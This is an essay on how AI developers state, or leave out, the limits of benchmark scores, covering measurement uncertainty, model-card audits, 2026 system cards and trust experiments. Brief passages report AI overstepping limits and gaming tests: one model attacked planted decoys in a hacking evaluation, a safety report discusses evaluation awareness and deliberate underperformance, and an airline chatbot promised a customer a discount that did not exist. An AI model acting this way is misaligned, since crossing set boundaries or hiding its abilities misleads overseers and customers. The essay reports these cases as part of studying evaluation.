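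A developer who finds leaked test questions can correct the score as well as report the leak. Suppose Kestrel's maker finds 50 of the 500 questions in its training data, all of which Kestrel answered correctly. On the other 450, Kestrel got 375 right, or 83.3%. If Osprey had seen none of the questions and got 369 of those 450 right, or 82%, Kestrel's lead shrinks to 1.3 points. This follows the GUM's approach, in which the evaluator corrects for every recognised significant bias and then reports the remaining uncertainty, including uncertainty about the correction. For example, a search for exact copies can miss paraphrases, so even 83.3% may be too high.

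In the GUM, JCGM accepts that an evaluator can't allow for a systematic effect that nobody has recognised, even though the effect still makes the result wrong. Measures of uncertainty also don't cover blunders in recording or analysing data. The 15 errors in the answer key don't affect the width of the interval until somebody checks the key.

### From a score to a claim about ability

To get from a score to her own leases, the lawyer needs further assumptions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka sort by the kind of conclusion they support. Applied to Heron's score of 90%, four of their five groups are these:

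- Internal validity supports the conclusion that Heron would score about 90% on more questions of the same kind. It requires enough questions, drawn independently from one population, and a model that has not learned from them.
- External validity supports the conclusion that Heron would do about as well on other reasonable tests of lease law.
- Content validity supports the step from those tests to the task itself. The questions have to cover the important parts of reviewing a lease, and the scoring has to reflect doing it well.
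- Consequential validity supports the conclusion that Heron will be useful to the firm. The metric has to reflect what mistakes cost, and share correct does not, because it counts a missed termination clause the same as a wrong postcode.

The interval from 87% to 93% belongs to the first group and addresses only one of the three conditions. The lawyer can use it to judge whether 500 questions are enough, assuming they were drawn at random and Heron hadn't seen them.

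ImageNet was for years the leading benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a study in which researchers rebuilt its test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models did 11 to 14% worse on the new images. The original test set was large enough to make sampling error small, so an interval based on it would have been too narrow to cover a drop that size. The drop was smaller for more accurate models, which led the researchers to attribute it to subtle differences in how they had collected the images rather than to years of tuning to the old ones. ImageNet's answer key was also flawed, since by one estimate about 20% of its images had more than one plausible label.

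However, the models' ranking hardly changed on the new images, and it held up on several other datasets too. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are good evidence of which models classify images better, but poor evidence of how often they will be wrong. A limits statement could make the same distinction. It would help little in comparing Kestrel and Osprey, because rankings are less reliable when the gaps are small. Freiesleben and Zezulka also discuss a contest to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, in which resampling the test data changed the winning model for school grades more than half the time.

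Researchers often claim more for language-model benchmarks than they did for ImageNet, with less support. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, all from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately.

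The lawyer's intervals assume that questions are sampled at random, but the review also found that only 17% of the benchmarks used random sampling, even in part. About 12% relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and another 27% did so to some extent. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics problems from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a score on those problems is a poor guide to performance on problems with awkward numbers. An evaluator can calculate an interval for such a benchmark, but it applies to exam-like questions, which few users care about.

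### Why validity has no plus or minus

Construct validity can't be added to the interval. To calculate an interval, an evaluator needs a defined quantity and some evidence of how far the estimate tends to be from its true value. "Legal ability" has no true value, and there is no better instrument to check the estimate against. More data of the same kind doesn't help. With 50,000 questions about English leases, the interval around Heron's 90% would shrink to about 0.3 points either way, but a lawyer in Texas would still know no more about how Heron handles Texas law.

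The GUM lets evaluators estimate uncertainty from judgement, so an expert could estimate that Heron's accuracy on this firm's leases probably lies between 60% and 90%. She can do this because "accuracy on this firm's leases" is a definite quantity that she could later check. But she has replaced the vague claim about legal ability with a narrower one, and it is still open to argument whether the narrower claim captures what she means by good legal work.

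Evidence can likewise put numbers on parts of the validity problem. The rebuilt ImageNet did this for one kind of transfer. A developer could have lawyers mark Heron's work on 200 real leases and report that score alongside the benchmark score. About 31% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review did compare their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Each such comparison gives a number for one use, without changing how well the general claim is supported.

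Some abilities may be too varied to measure with a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt that concepts such as poverty, or the quality of a PhD programme, lose part of their meaning when measured on one scale, and need several measures chosen to suit the purpose. Legal ability seems to be another such concept. A developer could report separate scores for finding clauses, spotting missing ones and explaining risks, and would then have less need for a caveat about what the total leaves out.

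Saxon and colleagues would go further and stop using general benchmarks to decide whether to deploy a model. They cite Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held responsible after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that did not exist. They doubt that any general benchmark could have predicted that failure, but the airline could have tested the chatbot against its own list of discounts.

### Numbers, words and unknowns

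A developer can therefore give some limits of a benchmark score as numbers and others only in words, and it can't describe a fault it doesn't know about. The table uses the invented figures from above.

| Limit | What someone has to do first | What the card can then state |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in which questions were drawn | Treat the questions as a random sample | A number: a gap of 3 points, ±3.2 |
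| Wording of the instructions | Test several wordings | A number: ±4.3 instead of ±3.2 |
| Wrong answer keys | Have lawyers check some of them | A number: about 3% of keys wrong |
| Leaked questions | Search the training data | A number: 83.3% without the leaked questions |
| Questions only on English law | Read the questions | Words: no evidence about other legal systems |
| No agreed definition of legal ability | Compare the questions with the work | Words: which parts of the work are missing |
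| A fault that nobody has thought of | Unknown | Nothing specific |

This doesn't quite match the earlier distinction between direct and indirect uncertainty. The answer key's error rate is a number, but it is indirect because it concerns the quality of the evidence.

The same limit can move from one group to another. Wrong answer keys are unknown until someone suspects them. After that, the developer can say in words that it hasn't checked, and once lawyers have reviewed a sample, it can give a rough rate. If they check 100 of the 500 keys and find 3 wrong, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. The limits a card can state therefore depend partly on how much the developer was willing to spend on checking, and a thorough developer may have a longer and more alarming list than a careless one.

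For this reason, it is useful to write "we did not search the training data for these questions." Unlike a general warning, this names a particular gap, which the lawyer can ask about or compare with what other companies did. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) worry about less visible gaps, which arise when evaluators make assumptions without noticing them. For example, reporting accuracy implicitly treats all errors as equally bad. Developers could state such limits quite easily once somebody had pointed them out.

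Limits that nobody has noticed do not widen the reported error bars. Fauriat (2026) argues this about anything an analysis leaves out in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, a review whose prose, he discloses, a language model wrote. One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had not given enough weight to how the rubber seals behaved in cold outside the range they had tested. He thinks no formal method can remove the problem, because every method includes some things and leaves out others, and he recommends outside reviewers and deliberate attempts to imagine failure. His argument is hard to test, but its basic point follows from the definition of an interval, which covers only the sources of uncertainty included in its calculation.

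A flat list of limits can also mislead, because the limits depend on one another. Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, compares them to a chain of custody, in which a problem at an early step affects everything after it. If the questions don't represent legal work, the lawyer can't fix that by subtracting a few points for wording and a few more for wrong answer keys. The ±3.2 is correct only if nothing further down the table is seriously wrong, and she can't learn that from a card that lists "sampling error: ±3.2" as the first of seven bullet points.

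### A norm for reporting and a claim about readers

This literature gives good support to the claim that a developer misdescribes a score by presenting it as a measure of legal ability without stating its uncertainty or the assumptions that connect it to legal ability. The GUM supports the part about uncertainty, and the work on validity supports the part about assumptions. But "Heron got 450 of these 500 questions right" is accurate without caveats, as long as the answer key is sound. The misdescription begins when the developer or the reader takes the 90% as a measure of more than performance on these questions.

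This literature doesn't address the separate causal question of whether stating the limits changes what readers do. JCGM says that the GUM does not discuss how people may use an evaluated uncertainty, for example to decide whether a course of action is safe. In its newer introduction, JCGM asks people who report results to make them understandable and usable to recipients, but it offers no evidence that recipients respond. Miller hopes that error bars will inform decisions, and Bean and colleagues provide a checklist for people who build benchmarks, but neither observed anyone reading a score.

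How a reader should respond also depends on the decision, as with the lawyer's threshold for buying Heron. If Kestrel and Osprey cost the same, Kestrel is the better guess even though the interval includes zero. But if Kestrel costs twice as much, she may be paying extra for a lead that doesn't exist.

In metrology, institutions largely settle in advance how much weight a stated measurement uncertainty gets. When an inspector checks a product against a specification, a decision rule can set out how to allow for the uncertainty, so the stated figure affects the verdict whatever the inspector thinks of it. Few law firms will have such a rule for buying software, so the effect of stating a limit there depends on the readers.

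## What model documentation discloses

Readers can respond only to the limits that a model card contains, and most cards have contained few. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest count, found 74,970 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022, of which 32,111 had a model card. The models with cards accounted for about 90% of downloads.

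Liang and colleagues searched the cards for keywords to see which sections the developers had filled in. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section. Across the site, the shares of cards with these two sections were falling.

They then sorted the contents of the limitations sections by topic. About 30% of the sections discussed limits of the data, 27% discussed limits of the model, and 11.6% contained a disclaimer. Among the cards of the 100 most downloaded models, only 39 had a limitations section, and 89.2% of those sections, or about 35, contained a disclaimer.

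### Disclaimers and limits on a score

Typical disclaimers warned that a model was "not intended for production" or should not be used as a clinical diagnostic tool. Heron's maker could similarly write that Heron is no substitute for legal advice. That would be just as true if Heron had scored 60% or had never been tested, so it doesn't help the lawyer decide how far to discount the 90% score. The statement "All 500 questions concern leases under English law" can help, because it describes the test that produced this score and would be false of many other benchmarks.

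A rough test of a sentence in a model card is whether a developer could paste it into another model's card unchanged. Liang and colleagues found some text that could be reused this way. Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 had a section that matched a template from an automated model-building tool.

The other two topics in the limitations sections mostly didn't concern the limits of a score either. Under data, developers discussed bias and gaps in the training data. Under the model itself, they gave facts such as the longest text it could process, or warned that it might have inherited biases from an older model. If the lawyer reads that Heron can't process leases longer than 100 pages, she learns something useful, but she still doesn't know whether its score of 90 is a sound guide to its work on shorter ones.

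So the 17.4% is weak evidence of how often developers qualified their results, because many had no results to qualify. Liang and colleagues found evaluation results in 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards, though some developers may have reported scores under other headings. Disclaimers can still help keep models out of unsuitable uses, but they don't help readers interpret a number.

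### The public record in 2026

The most recent large audit, *Evaluation Cards*, looks at evaluation results rather than model cards. It covers about 102,000 results, 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, using data from evaluation software, public leaderboards and contributions from 30 organisations. Its three main figures measure different things, and two are easy to misread.

Of 50,461 results, each a combination of one model, one benchmark and one metric, 96.5% lacked a record of at least one setting needed to reproduce them. The required settings were the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and the maximum answer length. Tests in which a model carries out a task over many steps also needed an evaluation plan and the limits set on the run. Counting a result as incomplete when only one setting was missing makes little difference to the figure, because the maximum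 length was missing from 95.6% of results and the temperature from 93.9%, so at least 93% lacked both.

For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results. The outside evaluators' database entries had 16.6% of the basic settings filled in, while the developers' had none. The true gap could be smaller, because some developers may have given their settings in long reports that nobody had transcribed into the database.

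The second figure is the median documentation completeness, which is the share of fields filled in for each benchmark, at 10.7%. *Evaluation Cards* lists 28 fields, including the benchmark's goals, a definition of what it measures, its intended uses and its known limitations, and gives partial credit for partial entries. The median benchmark therefore had the equivalent of 3 of the 28 fields filled in. The field for the score itself was always filled in.

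This second figure depends a good deal on how the project collected its data. Much of each benchmark's description comes from a separate, automatically generated benchmark card, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. For the other two thirds, many fields were probably blank from the start, even if the benchmark's creators had written a careful paper about its weaknesses. The 10.7% is good evidence that a benchmark's limits are rarely stored alongside its scores, but weaker evidence that nobody has written them down.

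However, benchmark creators also leave gaps. For *BetterBench* (2024), Reuel, Hardy and colleagues assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices in design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. For most of the benchmarks, the creators did not report the statistical significance of their results or make them easy to replicate. A developer who copies a benchmark's account of its limits into a model card will copy those gaps too.

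Third, only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. That party was often an outside evaluator. The developer was the only source for about 15% of results on multi-step tasks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and under 1% on safety benchmarks. When only one party reports a result, readers have nothing to compare it with, whoever that party is.

In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. Among all pairs with more than one reporting party, the share was only 7.2%, so the rate depends heavily on which results one compares. The threshold also doesn't account for chance. But if the lawyer sees only one company's score of 90 for Heron, she can't tell whether another tester would have got 84.

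### Limits beside scores in recent system cards

The companies with the most capable models write much more, and some of their limits statements are detailed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models help clinicians. Long answers tend to score higher on it, partly because they have more chances to meet the marking criteria. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction was:

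1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) ÷ 500 ≈ 3.5 points

The adjustment lowers Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI quantifies the limit by printing the adjusted score, the unadjusted score and the average length together in one table cell. The adjustment can change which model scores higher. On the original HealthBench, the older GPT-5.5 leads Astra 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment, but Astra leads 58.3 to 56.5 after it.

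Above the table, OpenAI writes that it believes the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, beyond which higher scores may mean little, and it recommends the Professional version instead. A reader who follows this advice will give less weight to the original's score of 58.3 and more to the Professional score of 64.7.

None of this protected readers from a misconfigured evaluation. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores to correct its mistake. Its notices of the change don't include the old scores, so later readers can't see how large the error was.

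A second example comes from ExploitGym, a hacking test in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. For some of the hardest problems, OpenAI planted a decoy in the equipment that runs the test, where a well-behaved model should not look. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of cases, while Astra did so in none. In the next paragraph, OpenAI warns that this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, since the test covers only two planted services during unusually difficult challenges.

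This caveat is specific and appears close to the result. It also qualifies a finding favourable to Astra, which makes it stronger evidence of candour. OpenAI expanded its account of these tests' limits six days after publication, so the card's first readers saw a shorter version.

OpenAI could have expressed part of this limit as a number. If a model makes no attacks in n independent attempts, the highest attack rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3 ÷ n. No attacks in 300 attempts would therefore be compatible with a rate of up to about one in 100. But the formula applies only to more attempts of the same kind. Nobody can calculate from these tests how Astra would behave on very different tasks, which is the part of the limit OpenAI described in words.

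The Astra card's most common warning is less specific. OpenAI built a set of safety tests called Production Benchmarks from conversations that its existing models had handled badly. Before giving the results, the company warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". At least five other parts of the card carry a similar warning. The reader learns why the error rates are misleading and in which direction, but not by how much.

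Unlike the caveat about the decoys, this one works in OpenAI's favour, because anyone who takes it seriously will think better of the model. The warning may well be right. But a limits statement reduces the weight of a score, which a developer has good reason to want when the score looks bad, so counting such statements is a poor way to measure a developer's candour.

The card also uses an interval and a caveat to address different problems with one comparison. In a table of attempts to trick models into giving harmful help, OpenAI prints 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Beside the table, it explains that the attacks had been designed to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse. The intervals account for chance variation but not for the choice of attacks. A reader who looked only at the brackets could conclude that Astra's lead was solid and miss that the test was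 harder on its predecessors.

Caveats in Anthropic's newest system card sometimes make a result look worse for the developer. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's account of an exercise in which teams of experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology and rare-earth problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. In the same account, Anthropic gives a specific caveat: the teams had significant operational problems, which may have come from the surrounding software rather than from the model. This suggests that the exercise may have understated what the model can do, which is unfavorable to Anthropic because the exercise tested dangerous abilities.

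Readers can work out the limits of some figures themselves. For example, 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario said that they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval around this 81% runs from about 54% to 96%, and the figure reflects the participants' own opinion. Mowshowitz raises a different objection, asking how high the results would have had to be for Anthropic to put the model in a higher risk category. Someone who has to judge the company's decision may need to know that threshold more than the margin of error.

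Hedges in a summary are harder to use. In the executive summary of its September 2026 system card, Anthropic attributes one of its judgements to "increased uncertainty" after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, and refers readers to a separate risk report. Readers can't tell from this general warning which scores to discount.

OpenAI's card for its next model is a middle case. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes its description of Bio-Probe, a test of whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI calls the test "internal, exploratory", which is vague, but also discloses that it uses 21 experimental results from seven academics. The second statement is more useful because readers can infer from it that each result makes up almost 5% of the test and that results from the same academic may resemble one another.

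The layout of a card can also indicate how much weight a developer gave a result. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations it used to assess dangerous capabilities from "additional informational assessments". This shows readers which results mattered to the company's decision, though those results may not be the ones that matter to them.

Google's documentation separates scores from their limitations the most. The July 2026 model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, which helps robots interpret their surroundings, refers readers to the release post for results and to the model card of a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, for known limitations (Google DeepMind, 2026). Readers have to open three documents to see a score and a limitation together, and the limitations are unlikely to be specific to the robotics tests.

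Even within one document, a result and its caveats can be far apart. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) begins assessing the model's chemical and biological capabilities on page 23. Its section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, which bears on whether the model was showing its real abilities, comes on page 31, so a reader who stops at the assessment will miss it.

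These examples show that developers can place specific limits right beside a score. The examples are a handful of passages from very long documents, so we can't infer from them how often developers do this.

### Why authors hold back

Some of the reasons are practical. Liang and colleagues cite an internal Hugging Face study in which users found the sections on limitations and intended uses the hardest to write. Writing a card need not take long, though finding out a score's limits can take much longer. For an experiment on downloads, a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models, spending about 40 minutes on each.

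Other reasons have to do with incentives, such as the fear that admitting limitations will get a paper rejected. For *REAL ML*, Smith and colleagues worked with 30 researchers in machine learning and nearby fields, and designed exercises to help researchers recognise and describe the limits of their own work. The exercises address the practical difficulties but do little to reduce the fear of rejection. Smith and colleagues thought that would take a change in the field's norms.

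The fear that admitting limitations will hurt a paper is reasonable if reviewers can't see the weaknesses that other papers leave out. If two papers have the same flaw and only one mentions it, reviewers may criticize that paper for the flaw and accept the other.

A company faces a similar disadvantage if it discloses a problem and its competitor does not. Kestrel's maker found leaked questions and could report 83.3% instead of 85%. If Osprey's maker never searches its training data, it will report 82% on its card with no mention of leaks. A hurried buyer might conclude that only Kestrel has a problem. A rule that applied to both companies would reduce this disadvantage. The interviews for *REAL ML* were about research papers, so they are only indirect evidence of how companies behave.

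### What the rules require

Until recently, developers had made only promises about disclosure. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to publicly disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google told the magazine that one was "forthcoming".

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned some of this into law. It requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to publish a transparency report with each new model, stating its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require developers to state the limits of a particular score. It prohibits materially false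 or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a badly overstated safety result but would not cover an overstated score on lease law.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring statements of limits. Makers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. For models that pose systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, the technical documentation must describe the evaluation results, the metrics and the method used to identify limitations.

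The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to run evaluations that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible, and to report on them to the European Commission's AI Office. The code requires them to publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

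Developers must describe an evaluation's limits in the most detail to a regulator and to business customers who build products on the model. The regulator can ask questions and demand more evidence, so it may need a written caveat less than other readers do. A law firm that only uses the finished product has no right to the same documents. A developer could meet these requirements and still advertise a score of 90 on a legal benchmark with no caveat beside it.

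## What happens when uncertainty is stated around a number

Suppose Heron's maker prints a limits statement beside the score of 90, and the lawyer reads it. The closest evidence on how she might react comes from experiments with official statistics. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) showed people a figure, added a range or a verbal warning for some, and asked how much they trusted the figure and, separately, its source. They ran four experiments online, with 4,249 people in all, and a fifth on the BBC News website, with 1,531 readers.

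### Ranges and warnings

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an official estimate that 1,484,000 people were out of work. One group saw only this estimate. A second group also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third group saw no range but read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

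People who saw the bare estimates rated their trust in them at 4.52 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.31 with the range, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The warning also lowered trust in the report's writers from 4.55 to 4.19, while trust in them was 4.58 with the range.

Combining the four online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that the verbal warning lowered trust in the number by a Cohen's d of 0.55. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. The drop in trust was therefore a little over half of that usual variation. If one person were drawn at random from those who saw the number alone and one from those who saw the warning, the first would trust the number more about 65 times in 100, compared with 50 if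 the warning had no effect.

The table gives all the pooled results, with the same odds in brackets. The odds assume that answers follow a bell curve.

| Compared with the bare number | Verbal warning | Numerical range |
|---|---|---|
| The number seems more uncertain | 0.88 (73 in 100) | 0.43 (62 in 100) |
| Less trust in the number | 0.55 (65 in 100) | 0.15 (54 in 100) |
| Less trust in the source | 0.21 (56 in 100) | 0.03 (51 in 100) |

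The 0.03 is too small to distinguish from zero. Officials who fear losing the public's trust by admitting uncertainty therefore have little to worry about if they use a range. But no wording significantly raised trust in the number or the source, so the experiments don't support O'Neill's suggestion that openness might build trust.

Small changes of wording sometimes mattered. In the third experiment, 1,200 people read versions of a news article about a fall in unemployment of 116,000. Calling the figure "an estimated 116,000" did not make it seem any more uncertain to readers. Adding "(range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did, without significantly lowering trust in the number, but giving the same range as "(±99,000)" lowered trust, with a d of about 0.35. Developers often report intervals with ±. However, ± had no significant effect on trust in the fourth experiment, where a nationally representative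 sample of 1,050 people read about migration from the EU. People with negative views of immigration trusted the migration figure less overall, but stated uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else.

Participants in the BBC experiment had come to the website to read the news. On 15 October 2019, the BBC reported that unemployment had unexpectedly risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. For some readers, chosen at random, it added "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". These readers rated the figure as slightly more uncertain than other readers did (d = 0.19), but showed no significant loss of trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. Participants were mostly men, unusually well educated, and already inclined to trust the statisticians. A third version of the article added only the words "an estimated", so the experiment didn't test an explicit warning.

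The range in the BBC article also included the old rate of 3.8%. A careful reader might still have trusted the 3.9% figure but doubted that unemployment had risen. The survey had no question about the rise, so it could not have detected that doubt.

### How much uncertainty readers take in

In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues varied the amount of uncertainty. They gave 877 people the unemployment estimate of 1,484,000, some with the original range, some with a range half as wide (1,448,500 to 1,519,500) and some with a range twice as wide (1,342,000 to 1,626,000). For the verbal warning, they wrote that the number could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower.

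The amount of stated uncertainty had no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed, but the result only just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.055, against 0.05), so a small effect may exist. If readers had taken in the size of the uncertainty, the number should have seemed least certain to those who saw the widest range or the words "a lot". Whether people saw words or a range made a much clearer difference.

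The amount of uncertainty had small effects on trust, but trust did not fall steadily as uncertainty rose. Average trust in the source was 4.34 at the lowest level of uncertainty, 4.01 at the middle level and 4.23 at the highest, and only the difference between the first two was significant. Readers evidently noticed that the number was uncertain, but there is little sign that they noticed how uncertain it was.

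Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that, without more context, participants could not tell whether a range was wide or narrow. That is plausible for the ranges, but it doesn't explain why "slightly" and "a lot" had such similar effects. Alternatively, the differences may not have mattered to participants. Even the widest range extended only about 10% either side of the estimate, and someone who just wants to know that roughly 1.5 million people are out of work could reasonably treat all three ranges alike.

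Two other results make this second explanation less convincing. In the first experiment, the ranges extended about 5% either side of the estimate for unemployment, 12% for tigers and 24% for global warming, yet people reacted similarly to all three. In the third, the fall of 116,000 could have been almost nothing or nearly twice as large, while the total of 1.42 million unemployed in the same article was almost certainly far more precise in proportion. Readers' answers about the two figures did not differ meaningfully.

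Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, made a similar comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who catch the disease need hospital care. Some also saw a range from 10% to 34%, and others a verbal warning. The standardised effects, which are roughly comparable with d, were small:

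| Compared with the bare number | Verbal warning | Numerical range |
|---|---|---|
| The number seems more uncertain | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| The number seems less trustworthy | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| The source seems less trustworthy | 0.09 | Not significant |

The top of this range was double the estimate, so readers who paid attention to its size should have found the figure very uncertain. Yet the range raised perceived uncertainty by less than a third of the 0.45 effect that much narrower ranges had in van der Bles and colleagues' first experiment. The two groups of participants differed in many ways, and people in the spring of 2020 may have assumed that any figure about the new disease was uncertain. The comparison provides no evidence that a range's width affects perceived uncertainty, but it can't rule that out.

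In a second study, Kerr and colleagues showed 2,309 people in the UK an estimate of daily COVID-19 deaths for either the past week or the coming week. The forecast was 591 deaths, with a range of 371 to 1,081. This time, adding a range did not make either number seem more uncertain. The verbal warning did, and it lowered trust in the number by d = 0.25 but did not affect trust in the source. People who saw neither a range nor a warning already rated the forecast as more uncertain than the figure for the past week. They seem to have judged uncertainty partly from what they knew about forecasts in general.

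Findings in the wider literature are more mixed. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describe an experiment in which people relied more on others' estimates, such as the calories in food, when these were given as narrow ranges than when they were given as wide ranges or single figures. Perhaps the width of a range matters more to people when the quantity is familiar and they have to make their own estimate.

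The width of the interval on Heron's card depends on how many questions are in the benchmark. With 500 questions, the score is 90 plus or minus 2.6. With 2,000 it would be plus or minus 1.3, and with 125, plus or minus 5.3. If the lawyer reacted to these intervals as people did to the ranges in the second experiment, she would trust the test of 125 questions about as much as the test of 2,000.

An interval's width also depends on its confidence level. The three ranges in the second experiment were 68%, 95% and 99.99% confidence intervals from the same data, although participants saw only a minimum and a maximum. Heron's maker could similarly halve the interval on its card by reporting it at 68% instead of 95%. A reader who ignores width won't be misled by this, but she also learns little from a fairly reported interval.

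### Limits that need words

Van der Bles and colleagues recommend giving a numerical range with the central estimate, and Kerr and colleagues advise using numbers rather than words where possible. This is sensible for an unemployment rate, because statisticians can calculate a range that covers much of the possible error in the figure.

This advice is harder to follow for benchmarks, because their most serious limits can often be stated only in words. Heron's questions, for example, cover only English law. If Heron's maker took the advice too literally, it would print the interval and leave out that caveat. Readers' trust would hardly change, but the lawyer would lose one of her best reasons to lower her estimate to 75.

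Both research teams mainly asked whether communicators can admit uncertainty without losing trust. A range does well by that standard because it barely changes trust. But if the lawyer gives the score too much weight to begin with, a range does not help her, because it leaves her trust almost unchanged.

Verbal warnings lower trust more than numerical ones, but readers can't tell from a vague warning how much to lower it. A lawyer in Texas who discounts a result a little for every caveat will discount it too much for a minor caveat about question wording and far too little for the caveat that the questions test English law. She will also prefer a card with one fatal caveat to a card with five trivial ones.

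The experiments may exaggerate this problem because their warnings gave so little information. "It could be somewhat higher or lower" gives no cause or direction. If the warning were "All 500 questions concern leases under English law", the Texas lawyer could work out that it matters a great deal. Van der Bles and colleagues suspect that people dislike ambiguity, in which case a specific caveat might reduce trust in a developer less than a vague one. They did not test caveats about the quality of the evidence behind a number, such as the one about leases.

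### John's argument against openness

The loss of trust after a verbal warning raises the question of whether openness can do harm. Stephen John (2018), in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, argues that it can, and that scientists have no basic duty to be open, transparent or even honest. His main case is climate science.

In John's account, people who learn from scientists rely on two assumptions. The first is that they should accept any claim that meets scientists' own standards of evidence. The second is that scientific institutions work well enough for scientists' public claims to meet those standards. Moore (2018) explains in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, a reply to John, that climate sceptics typically accept the first assumption and doubt the second. To judge whether institutions work well, the public relies on what John calls a folk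 philosophy of science, an idealised picture in which, for example, good scientists deliver certainty. Even good science doesn't match this picture, so showing people how science works may lead them to reject claims they ought to accept.

John's example is the "Climategate" affair of 2009, when climate scientists' emails became public shortly before an international summit. One scientist had written of using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Moore says that the emails showed nothing like fraud on closer inspection, but looked damning to people who did not know how scientists talk among themselves. John concludes that scientists should try to "well-lead" the public, which means guiding people to well-founded beliefs even if this requires masking some uncertainties.

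The same argument applies to benchmarks. A buyer who assumes that a proper test's answer key has no errors will think less of a developer that reports a 3% error rate in its key than of one that never checked. The first developer's openness would then have caused unwarranted distrust.

Van der Bles and colleagues make a point that answers part of John's argument, although they don't discuss him. Readers who had not considered that an unemployment figure might be uncertain were trusting it too much, so it is reasonable for them to trust it less once they see a range. Losing trust is harmful only when trust falls below what the evidence supports, and John would agree, since his concern is with warranted trust.

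Nobody has established how much trust the figures in these experiments deserved, so it is hard to say whether people overreacted. In the first experiment, the verbal warning lowered trust by about one point on the seven-point scale, which seems too much for estimates that were accurate to within about 5% to 24%. In the third, the range around the fall of 116,000 lowered trust by only 0.1 points, which seems too little given that the true fall might have been close to zero. If both impressions are right, John's worry applies to vague warnings, while ranges leave people trusting the figures too much.

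John's argument also has a condition that Heron's maker would struggle to meet. His one ethical rule is that scientists should avoid "wishful speaking", which he defines as "communicating ill-established claims for non-epistemic ends" (quoted in Barimah 2024, *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts*). A climate scientist can omit minor uncertainties about a well-established claim without breaking this rule, but a company breaks it if it presents 500 questions about English leases as proof of legal ability because it wants to sell software.

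Critics have found other weaknesses. Barimah objects that Climategate is a poor example of the dangers of openness, because the scientists had not been open. Other people leaked their emails, and Barimah thinks explaining the work from the start would have left less damage to repair. Moore points out that well-leading can't work if the audience knows about it, and that it assumes the audience already trusts the experts. A developer can't assume that trust if its readers suspect it of salesmanship.

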